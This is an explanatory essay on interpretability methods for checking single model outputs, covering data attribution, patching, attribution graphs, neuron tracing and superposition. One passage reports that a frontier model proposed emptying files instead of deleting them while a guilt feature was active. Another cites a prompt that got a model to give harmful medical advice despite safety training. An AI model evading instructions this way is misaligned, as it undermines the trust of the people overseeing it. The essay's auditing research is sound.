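Dai, Zhou and colleagues ran that test on their own data in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a Yale study from October 2026. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five models with 67 million parameters each. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it directly and used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They then retrained without these sentences, keeping the same starting parameters and data order.

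Removing the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and in every model. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but removing the evidence for a different one lowered it by only 0.3. Shared vocabulary did not explain the effect, since removing sentences selected by BM25 lowered accuracy less.

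Influence scores can therefore find training sentences that matter even though they don't resemble the test. But the result covers 60,000 sentences taken together and a whole grammatical phenomenon, so it does not show that any one sentence had as much influence as its score indicates, or that the same sentences determined a particular output.

### Testing the explanation of one output

Someone checking a single output can start with the highest-scoring training examples, but which examples score highest depends on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and found that rankings agreed moderately within a family of methods, such as those that use gradients, but little between families. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores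 for a single output tend to favour texts with similar wording. It instead measures influence on an internal direction that represents a concept, such as flattery. This is no faster, at about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, but a rough approximation takes under a minute.

Retraining a model without the suspected training examples can settle whether they influenced an output, though few studies do this for individual outputs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that open-ended text has no single source to check against, since it can combine facts, style and structure from many examples. Its retraining check covered four outputs and removed up to 100 examples for each.

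The predicted effect may also fail to appear. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used scores to select the fine-tuning examples that were estimated to do most to make four models decline unanswerable questions, or to stop them declining. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting random ones. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but predicted the effects of deletion poorly.

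If retraining without a group of examples changes the output, with the starting parameters and the order of the remaining examples held fixed, the output depended on that group in that training run. The checker still has to read the examples, because an answer can depend as much on a forged document as on an accurate one. An example with a score near zero may still have contributed, since a duplicate may be masking its effect. Retraining also changes parameters throughout the network, so comparing the two outputs cannot show which components carried the examples' effect in the original network.

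## Tracing the internal steps behind one output

To find out which components produced an output, researchers have to experiment on the trained network, mainly through ablation and patching. In both, they overwrite one component's activity, let the later components recompute, and compare the new output with the original.

### What to put in a component's place

The result depends on the replacement value. Zero ablation sets the component to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Patching copies its activity from a run on another input. At (1, 1), the XOR network has h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = h₁ − 2·h₂ = 0, and the three choices give different outputs:

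| Replacement | New h₁ | New h₂ | y with h₁ replaced | y with h₂ replaced | y with both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean over the four cases | 1 | 0.25 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched from (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Patching in both neurons' values from (0, 1) gives 1, the right answer for that input, because the two neurons carry all the information that separates the two inputs.

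In a language model, patching works best with a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. For example, the next word should be "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". If copying a component's activity from the singular run into the plural one shifts the model's prediction from "are" towards "is", the component carries information about whether the noun is singular or plural. Patching cannot detect components that do the same thing in both runs, such as those that make the model predict a verb. Ablation can, but it may push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

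Both experiments can show that a component matters, but not what its activity represents.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for diagramming the steps behind one output token. The diagram uses learned features instead of neurons, because a neuron in a language model often seems to respond to several unrelated concepts, though how often is disputed. The features are the units of a cross-layer transcoder, which the researchers trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many stand for something recognisable, such as the word "digital".

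A learned feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, the activations of that layer's features are

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ·xₖ)

where Eₖ is a table of trained weights. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, so the transcoder's reconstruction of the output at layer k is

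rₖ = D(1→k)·a₁ + D(2→k)·a₂ + … + D(k→k)·aₖ

where each D is another table of trained weights. If mₖ is the real MLP output, training minimises

Σ ‖rₖ − mₖ‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum runs over the layers and penalises reconstruction errors. The second runs over all the learned features, where aᵢ is a feature's activation and ‖dᵢ‖ is the overall size of its output weights. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the second sum is roughly a count of the active features. The researchers choose c and λ, and a larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

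Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. For the small model, an average of 88 features were active per token and the reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. For Haiku, the figures were 235 features and 21.7 per cent. They estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one high-end AI processor.

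### An exact match that proves little

Swapping every MLP output for its reconstruction gives a replacement model, whose errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, and including highly predictable tokens would probably have raised the figure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still cites the 50 per cent result.

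A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any one output. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, with two changes:

1. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction on that prompt.
2. They fix the attention weights at their values in the original run, along with the divisors that the model uses to rescale the residual stream.

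The error terms make every activation and logit match the original model exactly, but they would do so even for a very bad transcoder. They are also specific to one prompt, so the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

For example, we could replace the hidden layer of the XOR network with a single feature, g = x₁, and predict that y = g. At (1, 1) the prediction is 1 and the real output is 0, so the error term is −1. Adding it gives the corrected model y = g − 1, which outputs 0 at (1, 1) even though it ignores x₂. If we then change x₁ to 0, the real output rises to 1 but the corrected model's output falls to −1.

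A replacement can also work differently from the original network even when it needs no corrections. The formula ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives the right answer in all four cases of XOR. At (1, 1), both of its terms are zero, whereas the original network has two active neurons whose contributions cancel. At (0.5, 0.5), the formula gives 0 and the original network gives 1.

An exact match on one prompt is no evidence that the two models reach the output the same way. To find out whether they do, researchers have to disturb both models and compare the effects.

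### Drawing and pruning the graph

With the attention weights and divisors fixed, the input to each learned feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active learned features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

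where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the rate at which the target's input rises with it. This rate covers all the direct routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. Routes through other learned features have their own arrows.

In the XOR network at (1, 1), the arrow from h₁ to y has weight 2 · 1 = 2, and the arrow from h₂ to y has weight 1 · (−2) = −2. These add up to the output, 0. The graph of a language model follows the same principle as the linear formula for a ReLU network at a known input.

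A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of every weight, rescales the weights of the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1, and sums the influence along paths of every length, using the same matrix series as Walker and Ewetz. Taking absolute values stops opposite contributions from cancelling, so h₁ and h₂ would each get half of the influence on y. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98 per cent of the influence that remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows, and the graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

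Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for one prompt that ends in an acronym. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph explains. Error terms and pruned nodes both count as unexplained.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers simplify them by hand. They label each feature by reading texts in which it is active and checking which tokens it promotes. They also combine features with similar roles into groups called supernodes.

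### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

The main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with the single token "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym. The simplified graph has these steps:

1. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" are active at those words. Three different features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so they form one group.
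2. Attention carries this information to the end of the prompt, where it activates features for writing D, A and G in the right positions.
3. These features activate others that promote "DA" followed by another letter, and "DAG" itself.
4. The "DAG" features raise the logit for that token. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at the start of one, also raise it.

"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to, which the graph does not cover.

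To test these steps, the researchers changed the original model by reversing the sign of every activation in a group of features. Doing this to the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "DA" features, as expected from the graph. Reversing the feature for writing A had little effect on the output until the researchers made the change five times as strong. The effect was small partly because that group has only one feature, while the group for D has six.

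If the graph is right, the model built the acronym from the initials of the correct words, which is a sound way to get the answer.

### Testing the steps in the original model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a more specific test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph has a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", as well as a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state, so this is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

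Other tests matched the graph less closely. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

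Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in the features downstream. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence computed from the graph was 0.72.

They then made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the effects point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, so a graph is a better guide over a few layers than over many.

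Some of the agreement between these tests and the graph is guaranteed by the method. When researchers alter a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers and keep the attention weights at their original values. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the graph. Only indirect effects can differ, such as the effect of "Digital" on the output through the feature for D. In the case studies, the researchers usually chose the range that gave the largest effect, and they often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

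The transcoder's design can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each cover a single layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. These features and a Denmark feature also reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model contains the reinforcement loop, the graph leaves it out.

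A feature can have a high score in a graph without being enough to determine the output. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the three, five or ten highest-scoring units from graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The test held these units at scaled-up values while the prompt was edited, for example by adding a neutral phrase at the start. The output stayed the same in only 31 to 50 per cent of cases. The paper's own method searches for small sets of units that keep the output the same, and the sets it found did so about 92 per cent of the time. When the task was classifying film reviews, the sets averaged 1.5 units.

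This comparison favours the search, because the search adds units specifically to raise that percentage. The search also holds those units at 6.5 times the highest activation recorded on similar prompts. A unit that can force an output when held that high may have contributed only a little to the original output.

### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap is attention. Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this word to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt". The gap is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate further to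 find three features that seem to mark the correct option.

An attention weight depends on a product of information from two token positions, so explaining it requires scores for pairs of features. If 88 features are active at each position, there are 7,744 pairs for each attention head and each pair of positions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to explain attention through these interactions and added the results to attribution graphs. But the problem is still open. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, write that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token, and propose splitting attention scores into a few interpretable components.

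The error terms are another gap, since no arrows lead into them. In one test, a user asked Haiku to write malware in a request scrambled with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features. Transcoders are likely to do badly on unusual prompts like this one, which are often the ones people most want to check.

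*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a similar problem in earlier work that used a different kind of learned feature. The circuits that researchers interpreted in that work scored only 0.21 for faithfulness, where 1 would mean they fully reproduced the behaviour. Removing the error terms severely disrupted the model.

Newer transcoders reduce this gap slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures a replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that the graph traces all the way back to the prompt. Over 100 prompts, the paper's method scored 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a standard method with the same number of active features. Error terms still accounted for the other 38 per cent of the influence in the paper's method.

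Graphs also show only active features, although an output can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. The suppressed features are missing from a graph for a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those, the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Someone checking a particular output can't switch to an easier prompt, so the method will probably fail more often than it succeeds.

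### Tracing the model's own neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these gaps by tracing neurons directly. This requires no transcoder, so it involves no extra training and no error terms. Researchers had avoided this approach because circuits made of neurons seemed to need far more parts than circuits made of learned features.

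Two changes closed most of the difference. The first was to use the activity of the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, each of which mixes the activity of many neurons. The second was to replace integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes for each input, with a scoring method that needs only one and holds the attention weights and other nonlinear parts fixed during that pass.

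The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". Let m be the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong one. The researchers kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activity, and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

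Here m(C) is the result with only the circuit working normally, m(M) the result for the intact model, and m(∅) the result with every neuron set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole preference for the correct verb. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating only those 200 removed nearly all of the preference.

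Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, and this choice depended on fewer than one in a thousand of them, so the premise that nearly every component takes part in every output is misleading here. The other neurons may have been active, but their departures from the average hardly mattered. However, choosing between two verb forms is a very simple task, and the circuits did not include attention heads. Arora and colleagues also selected the neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each type of construction, so the circuits describe a general behaviour more than any single output.

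The faithfulness score also depends on the replacement value. In the XOR network at (1, 1), the circuit containing only h₁ scores −2 with mean ablation and −1 with patching from (0, 1). It has no score with zero ablation, because the formula would divide by zero. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that such scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method.

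Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example on the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. They found small groups of neurons that represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and altering these neurons changed the answer. Their account of the steps was similar to the original one, although the two studies traced different models using different kinds of parts.

### Describing the graphs automatically

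People still do much of the work of interpreting a graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Google model that handles images and text, but it relies on human experts to derive the final circuits. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step.

The system starts with a graph of neurons. For each neuron, it computes an attribution profile, which records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. It then groups neurons with similar profiles, keeping apart those that push the output in opposite directions. A person still chooses the number of groups.

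One language model writes a description of each group. Another model, given only the description and the texts, predicts the group's scores. The correlation between the predicted and real scores measures the quality of the description. For eight groups in the state-capital task, the automatic descriptions of which input tokens mattered averaged 0.774, compared with 0.779 for human labels. The automatic descriptions of effects on the output averaged 0.812, compared with 0.648 for human labels.

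The system writes several descriptions for each group and keeps the highest-scoring one, which gives it an advantage, but it still did worse than people on some groups. For the neurons that promote "Austin", its description of the relevant inputs scored 0.437, while the human label scored 0.665. A good score means only that the description matches the profile, so researchers still have to alter the neurons to test whether they have the described effect. The paper does this for a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice despite its safety training, and finds groups of neurons that researchers can adjust to change the response. An appendix repeats some of the analyses on Qwen3 32B, a model with four times as many parameters.

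The available results are less detailed for the much larger models now in use. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises how Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview before the model's announcement in April 2026. The researchers used learned features from a single middle layer and chose which to examine by gradient-based scores. In one case, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Such a finding can alert a person to a suspicious action, but features from one layer cannot show the sequence of steps that led to it.

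## How separable the parts of real networks are

Researchers developed learned features because individual neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. In late 2026, several groups argued that this impression was largely mistaken. If they are right, a person tracing an output can often study the network itself instead of a replacement model. But a neuron with a clear meaning can still affect the output in a way that depends on other neurons, so the experiments on how parts combine matter just as much.

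### Three concepts in two neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. One such neuron, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text (Anthropic, 2023). The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely.

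Two neurons can store three concepts if each concept has its own pair of activations:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Plotted as points, these pairs form an equilateral triangle centered on zero. When several concepts are active, the network adds their pairs. To read a concept, a later component multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's pair, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

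| Active concepts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is active, its reading is exact because the ReLU removes the unwanted readings of −0.5. When two are active, each halves the other's reading, and when all three are active, every reading is zero. This interference affects later components as much as it affects a person inspecting the neurons, since both receive the same two numbers. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example with five concepts in two neurons, where a network with "dog" and "heart" active together might read them as "apple".

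Interference has little effect overall if the concepts rarely occur together. If each of the three is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, two or more are active together on only 0.03 per cent of inputs, compared with about 22 per cent if each is active on 30 per cent.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose two neurons store only two concepts, as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both concepts, but the concepts do not interfere, since reading one gives the same result whether or not the other is active.

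### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues traced the curve detectors. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper that made it famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron, and that it detects V shapes.

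It is easy to find a feature two things share after the fact, so the neuron's responses to new cases matter more. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The cat-and-car description would not have predicted any of these results. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata later clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

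Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise in a similar way, through what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron branches out from one meaning into related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination was arbitrary.

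He also thinks poor design makes some neurons hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after he added later architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the large ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. On the superposition account, the small networks should instead have combined unrelated concepts in the same neuron, because they had too few neurons to separate them.

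This is good evidence about one family of image classifiers. It also means that separability depends partly on how a network is engineered. But even with a clean V-shape neuron, a person cannot tell whether the image shows a cat or a car without knowing what else is active in the network.

### The estimate of 90 per cent

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

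A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current language models multiply two numbers that they compute from the residual stream x:

a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

Here g and u are lists of trained weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be too. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of numbers. Positive and negative activations therefore push the stream in opposite directions.

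Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes a network look more separable than counting whole neurons does. In the triangle example, neuron 2 is positive for B and negative for C, so each pole represents only one of them, although the neuron represents both. But the negative pole of neuron 1 represents both B and C.

The percentage also depends on how the audit treats weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. A judge could count these as one job or, more strictly, as several. An automated tool also found apparently unrelated jobs for this neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when in many of those cases the neuron was predicting the word "boat". Cammarata says that in samples he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly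 active, but he warns that the samples were small and advises against relying on a single score.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that some of the examples still look polysemantic to him and that he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

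The 90 per cent figure is not directly comparable with earlier results, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out, so the contrast is less dramatic than it first appears. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports what seems to be the count behind that figure: 5,203 of roughly 307,000 neurons had written explanations that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity. The 90 per cent figure comes from a different model, counts poles rather than neurons, and is based on whether a pole has one main job.

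A better comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so better tools and a more generous criterion have changed the result, though it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

A stricter way to test a description is to make predictions from it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B this way. AI agents wrote the descriptions after experimenting on the neurons. Given only a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random passage with 95 per cent accuracy. But random passages are easy to rule out, so a description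 such as "place names" would often pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado.

In a more demanding simulation test, they ablated a neuron and then replaced its activity with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

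Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activity by the other components it worked with, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

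In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This rate is more useful for local verification than a count of neurons with one meaning, because someone checking one output needs to know only what a neuron means on that input. A neuron that means different things on different inputs is a problem for someone describing the whole network.

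Facts were harder to separate into parts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons were individually interpretable because they represented concepts related to the fact, but no single neuron was responsible for the answer.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Arora and colleagues traced verb agreement to about 200 neurons, but most predictions probably need many more. In their main test of how many neurons are needed, Tigges and colleagues switched off the least active 92.2 per cent at each token, counting only the neurons they were studying, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

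That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. It also has a shared expert that processes every token, which the test left unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12 per cent.

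The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep at each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. These are the results for the models without experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
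| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as model size increased. The premise that nearly every component takes part in every output is therefore wrong for these models, but the neurons that are needed are still far too many for a person to examine.

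These counts may be too high, because the rule keeps the most active neurons and a better rule might need fewer. They may also be too low for a particular output, since one prediction can change a lot even when the average loss rises only slightly. Neither study shows how the neurons it keeps depend on each other.

### Components that compensate

Ablation experiments give more direct evidence of dependence. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output, which they called name movers. When they ablated all of these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying.

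The max example from the second section, a + ReLU(b − a), shows how this can happen. When a = b = 1, the first term contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, but setting a to zero raises the second term to 1, so the output stays at 1. Reading off the direct contributions in the intact network would give a all the credit, while ablating a would give it none.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports the same behaviour between whole layers. Ablating one attention layer of a language model caused a later layer to compensate. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random components during training and so might encourage redundancy. The paper also reports that layers were usually only loosely coupled, with each ablation affecting a small number of later layers. That is much less interdependence than the argument against local verification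 assumes.

Compensation is also incomplete. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Part of the repair came from the step that rescales the residual stream before the output. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. This could restore up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect without any component acting as a backup.

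For a single output, a researcher can measure how much later components compensate for an ablated head. If the head directly adds 2 to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. The researcher can then compare their activity before and after the ablation to find which ones compensated. Reporting only the 0.5 would understate the head's direct effect.

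### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

If components can replace each other, different circuits may reproduce the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks on logical functions such as XOR. The networks were small enough to try every candidate circuit. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. So the ambiguity in Hadad and colleagues' six-component example also arises in networks that nobody designed to be ambiguous.

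Even if two circuits are each sufficient to produce an output, the network may not have used both equally on a given input. Measuring their activity, and the effects of altering it, may still distinguish them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats how to divide a network into parts as an unsolved problem.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turns the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. A circuit should perform as well as the full model, so each should beat the other on about half of the inputs. Removing the circuit should eliminate the behaviour, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. Of the six circuits tested from the literature, those built into a network by hand matched these ideals well, while those discovered in trained transformers matched them to varying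 degrees.

Trained networks concentrate some behaviours in small sets of components, but these sets often lack sharp boundaries, and components outside them may still contribute to those behaviours.

### Telling AND from OR

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a circuit by whether they combine in an AND, OR or ADDER gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes its own share. Researchers can tell the types apart by patching in both directions between a prompt that produces the behaviour and an altered prompt that does not.

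| Gate | Corrupting one input in the working run | Restoring one input in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Stops the behaviour | Has no effect |
| OR | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |
| ADDER | Removes one share | Restores one share |

Most circuit searches patch in only one direction. A search that corrupts connections one at a time will discard one input of an OR gate as unnecessary and then keep the other as essential. Which input it keeps depends on the search order, so two runs can return different circuits for the same behaviour. Chen, Zhu and colleagues show that patching in both directions recovers the missing connections without much more computation.

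This reduces the need to test every pair but cannot remove it. Suppose a component is active when at least two of its three inputs are present. Corrupting one input leaves the component active because two remain, and restoring one input in a run where all three are corrupted leaves it inactive. Neither test shows an effect, although the three inputs together determine the result.

### Clear parts with joint effects

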